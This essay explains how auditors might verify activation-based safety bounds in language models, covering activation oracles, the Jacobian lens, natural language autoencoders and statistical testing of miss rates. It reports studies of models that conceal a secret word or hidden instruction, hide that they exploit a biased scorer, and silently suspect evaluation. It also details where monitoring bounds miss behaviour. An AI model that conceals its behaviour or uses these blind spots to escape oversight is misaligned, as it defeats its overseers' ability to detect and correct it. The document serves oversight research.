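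A control group would be easy to add. Half of the players could study AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions before everyone took the same final test. Schut and colleagues published the positions they used, so others could run this experiment, although AlphaZero's code and games remain private. They call their study a proof of concept and say a larger one is needed.

### A skill without a description

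One of the concepts shows how hard it is to say what the players learned. In the first example, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance left a weakness near Black's king. In AlphaZero's line, White gives up the queen a few moves later for a knight and a bishop, with no immediate win. White then stands better, but would be lost if Black's pawn had not advanced.

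In another example of the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move and later offers the pawn in front of its own king. The grandmaster missed this too. The grandmaster's score on this concept rose from zero to two out of four.

Schut and colleagues suggest that both plans exploit an opponent's weaknesses for long-term or preventive purposes, often by moving pieces to better squares. That description would fit much good chess, and they acknowledge that it may not be clear exactly what the examples have in common. They also calculated how the vector relates to named concepts and found connections with "space" and "recapture", but these connections don't define it either.

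Hewitt and colleagues, who propose coining new words for machine concepts, call AlphaZero's concepts alien but learnable. In the experiment, the grandmasters studied examples of the concepts instead of descriptions in words. Like the reporter in the diamond vault, a player may therefore have learned a different rule that gives the same answers, such as "consider the quiet move that looks wrong".

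Auditors may still be able to use a skill they can't describe. An auditor who had learned a native feature from examples could predict which new cases a bound would forbid, but couldn't write the rule down for a regulator or court to examine. Others would have to learn the concept themselves or trust the auditor's judgement based on past predictions.

### Testing the auditor

In 1988 Donald Michie called machine learning "ultra-strong" if the machine can teach people what it has learned well enough to measurably improve their performance. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that AI systems for science should aim for this, so that people don't have to accept discoveries on authority. It adds that different people may need different explanations, so one that works for a world champion might not help an inspector.

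An auditor, however, needs to recognise a concept, which is different from playing well with it. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a more direct test. A person studies a machine concept, perhaps with quizzes from the model, and then predicts the concept's value in new cases. The researchers compare each prediction with the value computed from the model.

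The grandmasters' test could not measure this kind of recognition because every position in it was a prototype. Someone who always answered "the concept is present" would have been right every time. A test of whether an auditor knows where a bound stops also needs cases where the concept is absent, including some that look very similar to cases where it is present.

In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) test explanations that language models write for chess moves. They give a model some positions that follow a strong engine's best move and others that follow a weaker move. The model must write a rule that is true of the first group and false of the second. They then test the rule on new positions, including "nearby negatives", which follow the good line until a later mistake loses the advantage. The rule's score is its accuracy on whichever group it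 handles worst.

One rule from Anthropic's Opus 5 required only that each side have a queen and at least one rook. It fitted the examples the model had seen but was also true of all eight nearby negatives, so it scored zero. When the researchers simply asked for rules, the eight models averaged between 0.03 and 0.17 out of 1. With a method that first collects rules true more often in winning positions than in losing ones, the best average was 0.30. The method also found useful rules in Go, draughts and shogi.

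Fifteen titled chess players compared the two kinds of explanation and preferred those from the new method in 60% of 232 choices, but the margin of error includes an even split. Press and Golubev also don't claim that their rules match the engine's reasoning. An auditor would need to know the concept the engine uses, and a rule can be clear and true of good chess without describing that concept.

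### What chess makes easy

When auditors learn a native feature in any field, developers can check the auditors' predictions against the network's activations. In chess, people can also check whether the concept is any good. If AlphaZero prefers an odd queen move, they can play out the position or consult another engine.

Most safety questions have no such check. Suppose a developer believes that a certain feature of a language model indicates deception, and an auditor learns to predict when that feature will become active. Perfect predictions would show that the auditor has learned what the bound forbids, but not that the forbidden outputs are deceptive, since the auditor might have learned the network's mistakes along with its concept.

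Schut and colleagues also chose which concepts to teach, which an auditor can't do. They filtered for teachable concepts, which was sensible for an experiment meant to show that people can learn something from AlphaZero, but this discarded the concepts that would be hardest to audit. The filter removed 97.6% of concepts, but that figure doesn't estimate how many are unteachable, because the filter also depended on finding an earlier version of AlphaZero that didn't yet know the concept. Passing the filter didn't guarantee that people would learn a concept either, as five of the 13 concepts brought no improvement.

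A developer could build bounds only from concepts that auditors have learned. People could then check every condition, but a harmful plan that depended on an unteachable concept might go undetected. The search also covered only concepts that correspond to a single direction, so the experiment did not test how well people could learn more complicated ones.

### Learning from machines outside the experiment

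Go players have had much longer to learn from machines. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) examined professional games from 1980 to 2026. To measure how strongly the unsettled parts of a board depend on each other, they added stones at random and checked which areas changed together in an engine's forecast of who would control them. After AlphaGo's victory in 2016, professionals kept more of the board unsettled at once, which brought their play closer to the engines' play.

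However, the rise had begun around 2008, when Go programs were much weaker. A historical trend can't show what caused it, and this one doesn't show that players learned any particular concept from an engine's activations. Professionals still made more errors as the fighting became more complicated, while the engines' error rates seemed to stay low.

Scientists may get a machine's answers without learning its concepts. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) points out that AlphaFold predicts protein shapes at a superhuman level but has not yet given biologists new intuitions. For a machine's strategy to survive among people, they must be able to recognise that it is better, learn it and pass it on. An auditing agency would face a similar requirement whenever an auditor left. Without a written definition of the concept, the replacement would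 have to learn it from examples again.

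## Translating activations into words to audit a safety bound

An auditor doesn't always have to learn a native feature from examples, as the grandmasters did. Suppose a company provides the rule "stop the model when feature 5120 is stronger than 8" and says this feature marks attempts to mislead the user. The auditor can read the inputs that trigger the feature, change its strength and watch what the model does, have another language model describe the activations in words, and test the rule on cases people can judge.

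### Triggers and interventions

The easiest check is to run a large collection of text through the model and read the passages where the feature responds. Because the rule's threshold is 8, the auditor should sample passages that score just above and just below it, and add some that the company has never seen. If the auditor reads only the strongest passages, and these score 60 and all come from novels about con men, the auditor will learn little from them about a passage that scores 9. Near the threshold, the auditor might find a sales pitch that leaves out a drawback at 7.5 and a plan for a surprise party at 8.5.

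These passages show what accompanies the feature, but not whether the model uses it. To find out, the auditor can change the feature and see how the model's answers change, but the result may depend on the task. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced the internal direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

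An auditor who asked only the first question would think this direction controlled the model's use of Spanish. The auditor of feature 5120 therefore needs to observe whether the model actually misleads people, because its answers to "Are you misleading me?" may depend on something else.

### Activation Oracles

Neither check puts the feature's meaning into words. An Activation Oracle is a language model trained to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model they want to study, called the target, and train a small set of extra weights. They record activations while the target processes a text, then give the oracle a question with a placeholder for each recorded activation. After the oracle's second layer, they add the recorded activation $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$ at the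 placeholder:

$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The fraction rescales $v$ to the length of $h$. If $h$ has length 50 and $v$ has length 200, $v$ shrinks to a quarter of its size. The oracle can therefore accept activations of any size, including the direction of a single dictionary feature. But if the auditor supplies only the direction of feature 5120, the input is the same whether the feature's strength is 7 or 70, so the oracle can't help the auditor judge a threshold of 8. If the auditor supplies the target's whole activation instead, the rescaling preserves the feature's share of the total.

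The training set has about a million examples. In roughly 600,000 of them, the oracle has to produce up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the recorded activations. The others are questions about instructions the target received, such as "What is the assistant's tone?", and yes-or-no questions about texts. The researchers know all the answers because they have the texts.

In the main tests, the oracle answers questions about things that the text doesn't contain. In one, the target has learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. In another, it secretly follows an encoded instruction. In a third, it has learned facts about 100 fictional people, and the oracle has to name a person's favourite food or sport from activations recorded while the target reads only the name.

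| Task | Oracle's accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Name the secret word | 21% | 4% for the best earlier interpretability method |
| Identify the hidden instruction | 59% | 52% for the best earlier interpretability method |
| State a fact about a fictional person | About 14% | About 5% for an oracle without this training |

The last row covers open models, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. These are improvements, but the oracle is still wrong about the secret word four times out of five. Nobody trained it to express uncertainty, so it often answers even when its confidence is low. For the fictional people, asking the target directly worked far better, and the target answered over 80% of open-ended questions correctly. An auditor needs an oracle mainly when the target might not answer honestly.

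In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested the published oracles on new tasks. In one test, the target had to solve a problem that either gave the length and width of a swimming pool or left them out. They found 54 fragments of the target's reasoning, such as "No, because it's a", that didn't reveal which version it had received. The target's internal state should still have differed between the versions, since in one it lacked information it needed. But the oracle gave the same classification for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases, and it never correctly identified what was missing.

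In another test, about half of the oracle's answers were vague or generic. On arithmetic problems, it kept predicting 10 and 12, even when the answer was −8,369. It did better when the researchers pushed the target slightly along a "pirate" direction, detecting the change while the target's text still looked almost normal. The oracle must therefore sometimes use information beyond the text.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) argue in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that some of the poor results come from the scoring. Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The original oracle almost always answered "No" when asked about it, so its accuracy was 50%. But it leaned less towards "No" when the right answer was "Yes", so its AUC was 0.83. Scoring can't be the whole explanation, because the oracle's AUC was only 0.60 in Jakkli and colleagues'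 own sycophancy test.

Bauer and colleagues also trained better oracles by using questions about what the target would reason next instead of questions about its instructions. The new oracles give more specific answers but still often make things up. An auditor can reduce this problem by asking the same question ten times and keeping an answer only if at least eight of the replies agree. On the secret-word task, 94.3% of the kept answers were correct, compared with 46.6% without this filter, but only 19.4% of the questions still got an answer. This filter also can't remove a mistake that the oracle makes every time.

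An auditor who can list the possible answers in advance can do better by having the oracle score each one. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways of estimating an oracle's confidence, using four oracles and 6,000 samples for each combination. Scoring every answer on a list gave the highest accuracy and best separated right answers from wrong ones. For feature 5120, the list might contain "misleading the user", "sales talk", "fiction about crime" and "uncertainty". If the feature's real meaning isn't on the list, the oracle can only choose a wrong answer.

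### The J-space

Gurnee and colleagues get their words from the target itself, without training another model to describe it. They ask which words a small change in an activation would make the target more likely to produce, either immediately or later. For each layer $\ell$, they calculate

$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}},$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the last layer's activation at the same token or a later one. The derivative shows how much each number in the last layer changes when a number in the earlier layer changes slightly. Averaging over 1,000 texts removes effects that depend on one particular text. The target's final step converts activations into scores for words, and combining it with $J_\ell$ gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Gurnee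 and colleagues call this method the Jacobian lens.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that needed a similar unspoken step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time.

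The J-space is the set of activations formed by adding together a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. Gurnee and colleagues chose that limit because about 25 directions are typically active at once. To measure how much of an activation belongs to the J-space, they find the point in the J-space closest to it and treat the remainder as outside.

At every layer, the J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. Even for a concept the target can easily talk about, about 93% of the variation in the concept's representation lies outside the J-space. But the small part inside has the most influence on what the target reports it is thinking of. When the researchers swapped only that part, the new concept entered the target's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped only the part outside.

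These figures measure variation in activations, not computation, so they don't mean that 90% of the target's processing happens outside the J-space. The researchers tested the J-space's role more directly by removing the ten strongest lens directions at each token, across many layers, except those for words the target was about to write. The target still did about as well at multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and finding answers in a passage, but its accuracy on questions that needed two steps of reasoning fell almost to zero. So the target can do much of its ordinary work without the J-space, but not reasoning that depends on an unspoken intermediate step.

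Two experiments show how a safety bound that relies on the lens could fail. In the Spanish experiment, "Spanish" appeared in the lens even while the target was continuing the passage. A bound that stopped the target whenever "Spanish" appeared could catch it writing Spanish, but one that only removed the "Spanish" direction would not stop the writing. In another experiment, the target had to continue a text with lines of equal width. It broke the lines at about the right place, which requires keeping track of their length, but no numbers appeared in the lens. A bound triggered by numbers in the lens would have missed the counting.

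When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the J-space that had been absent during the original task. An auditor's question can likewise introduce a concept. To check whether feature 5120 has a counterpart in the J-space, the auditor should therefore examine activations from ordinary conversations, not from an interview about deception. Even then, the lens might show nothing if the model had learned to mislead customers as a matter of routine.

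The lens also works only in layers from about a third of the way through the network onward. In its basic form, it covers only concepts with a single-token name, so it could show "trick" or "secretly" but not a sentence about who is tricking whom.

### Descriptions that have to rebuild the activation

A later kind of translator writes full sentences without receiving a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the target together. The first reads an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$. The second sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation as $\hat h(z)$. Training minimises the average of

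$$\lVert h-\hat h(z)\rVert^2.$$

Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that the researchers use this test because nobody knows what an activation really encodes. They can't check a description directly, but they can check whether it contains enough information to recover the activation.

They report that the rebuilt activations recover between 0.6 and 0.8 of the variation. Suppose the average squared distance is 100 between an activation and the overall mean, and 30 between an activation and its rebuilt version. The share recovered is then $1-30/100=0.7$. A description could still leave out something important. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation, so a description might omit everything in it and lower the share recovered by only about 0.1.

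The descriptions also contain many false claims, and their frequency hardly changed during training. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually made the rebuilt activation worse than deleting a false one did, but not reliably enough to tell whether an individual claim was true. All these comparisons concern claims about the text, which people can check by reading it, so they don't show how often claims about the model's reasoning are false.

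Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some of those claims by editing the descriptions. They told Claude Opus 4.6 in a hidden instruction that it would be rewarded for even numbers, then had a user ask for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation at that token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a change in a random direction had less effect. The edit only turned the reward into a penalty, so it probably changed how the model represented the consequences of giving an even number. A similar edit, meant to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", worked only about half the time.

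The method also helped in a test where the answer was known. Researchers had trained a model to exploit the biases of the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Automated auditors with access to the descriptions could discover the cause of the model's behaviour without seeing its training data, but the descriptions had to come from the right layer. Descriptions from about halfway through the network mentioned the biased scoring system. Those from two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not the system, so an auditor who read only these could have missed what connected the biases.

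### The translator is another reporter

An Activation Oracle is a reporter like the one in the diamond vault, so it may give the answer a reader of the text would expect instead of describing what the activations represent.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested translators on a benchmark with questions such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3.1 8B as both target and translator, a translator trained on activations averaged 64%, and so did the same language model when given only the text. With Ministral 8B, the model given only the text did better, at 68% against 61%. Good results on this benchmark therefore don't show that a translator has learned anything from the activations beyond what is in the text. When the translator had learned facts that the target had not, it often reported them as if they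 came from the target.

Jakkli and colleagues found the same problem with a Chinese model that avoids politically sensitive subjects. Their oracle revealed some of the censored facts, but did so more readily when they gave it no activations. Training it as an oracle had apparently weakened the censorship, and the oracle was answering from what it already knew.

Now suppose feature 5120 responds to sales talk, whether honest or not. The auditor gives a translator the activations from a salesman's promise that sounds too good to be true, and the translator outputs "the model is trying to mislead the user". The company and the auditor both find this convincing because they would have guessed the same from the text. But the rule would still trigger on an honest sales pitch and might miss a lie about someone's medical results.

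Several checks reduce this risk, each by ruling out a different source for a plausible answer:

| Possible source of the answer | Check |
|---|---|
| Words near the activation | Keep the words the same but change the model's state, as in the swimming-pool test |
| The translator's own knowledge | Ask the same question without any activations |
| The wording of the question | Reverse the order of the options, or use a translator that receives no question |
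| A lucky guess | Ask several times and compare neighbouring tokens |

Training a translator to rebuild activations also helps, because the training doesn't reward descriptions for pleasing a reader. But before this training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues taught their translator to imitate summaries of the text, and those summaries alone recovered 30% to 40% of the variation in the activations. So part of a good reconstruction score can come from summarizing the text.

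Their tests on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, show why the choice of check matters. The descriptions suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 often suspected a test without saying so. When the researchers made the test prompts more realistic, the descriptions mentioned testing as often as before or less often. This would happen if the translator was reading the model's suspicion, but also if it had reconstructed the prompt and assessed how artificial it looked. The researchers also pushed the activations towards or away from evaluation awareness, and the descriptions shifted accordingly. This is better evidence that the translator was reading the model's suspicion, because the researchers changed the activations rather than the prompt.

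The most convincing descriptions led to findings that people could confirm without the translator. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions kept mentioning Russian long before the model wrote any, so the researchers suspected that its training data included prompts translated from Russian into English, with the answers left in Russian. They searched the data and found some. A description of feature 5120 should likewise lead to a prediction that could fail, such as "the feature will stay weak in an honest advertisement and become strong in a friendly lie".

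### What would count as a belief

The company says that its feature marks attempts to mislead. Misleading someone usually means trying to make them believe something you don't believe yourself, so the claim assumes that the model has something like beliefs. Researchers sometimes build the same assumption into their questions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an Activation Oracle whether the model "believes" it is in evaluation or in deployment. It presents the two options in both orders because oracles can be biased towards the last one, but this doesn't establish that the model has such a belief.

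*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for judging whether an internal representation counts as belief-like. It should be accurate on subjects where we expect the model to know the truth. It should be coherent, so that a representation giving "the parcel has arrived" a probability of 0.9 doesn't also give "the parcel has not arrived" 0.8. It should be uniform, working the same way for parcels, medicine and geography. And the model should use it, so that changing the representation changes what the model does.

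These standards would rule out many probes, but a representation of what an observer would believe might still meet all four. It could be coherent, uniform and accurate wherever people can check, and the model could use it when deciding what to write.

David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes finding a concept in a network from finding an attitude towards a proposition. If the word "bomb" appears in the Jacobian lens, the model might believe that there is a bomb, suspect it, want one or be reading a novel about one. A safety bound usually needs to tell these cases apart. Chalmers proposes the goal of "thought logging", a running record of what an AI system believes, wants and considers likely. A list of active features doesn't provide this, because it doesn't show how the concepts fit together or what attitude the model takes. Natural-language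 descriptions can express both, but so far their details are wrong too often for them to serve as such a record.

A company can avoid some of this difficulty by making a narrower claim, such as "Feature 5120 is strong when the model's answer contradicts a document it has just read." This claim isn't about belief, and anyone with the document can test it.

### Testing on cases people can judge

Whatever the feature means, the auditor can collect real violations and count how many the rule misses. Suppose it misses a share $p$ of them. The chance of seeing no misses in $n$ independent trials is

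$$(1-p)^n.$$

With 3,000 trials, this chance falls below 5% once $p$ exceeds 0.0998%. An auditor who sees no misses can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 0.1%. This limit is approximately $3/n$ for $n$ trials. A single miss in the 3,000 trials would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

All 3,000 trials have to be violations. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a violation, an auditor sampling at random would need about three million conversations, and someone would have to find the violations among them. Auditors will probably write most of the violations themselves, but then the result covers only violations like the ones they thought of.

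The trials also have to be independent. If the auditor writes 100 scenarios and rewords each one 30 times, the 30 versions may all succeed or fail together. If they do, there are only 100 independent trials, and the limit rises to about 3%. Attackers are a further problem because they don't choose their attempts at random and can keep using any wording that works.

Even a perfect test of this kind covers only the violations that people can recognise. Let $u$ be the share they can't recognise, $m$ the miss rate for the ones they can, and $s$ the miss rate for the ones they can't. The total miss rate is

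$$(1-u)\,m+u\,s.$$

If people can't recognise 1% of violations and the rule misses all of those, the total could be as high as $0.99\times0.1\%+1\%$, or about 1.1%. More testing barely helps:

| Trials without a miss | Limit for violations people can judge | Limit for all violations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.99% | 1.98% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.01% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1.00% |

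The 1% is also an assumption. An auditor can't count the violations that nobody recognises, but can make a rough estimate by planting some. For example, one team could build 200 violations into transcripts or models, as researchers did with the secret words, and a second team could try to find them. If the second team missed four, that would suggest $u$ is about 2%. The auditor could then check whether the rule caught those four. If it did, that would be some evidence that the rule detects things people can't see, which is the main reason to write a bound over activations.

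The 200 planted violations include only ones that somebody knew how to design, so this test can't show whether the rule would catch a theft that relied on a property of transistors that no human understands. The auditor's report should state the assumed value of $u$ next to the 0.1%, because the total depends much more on that assumption than on the number of trials.
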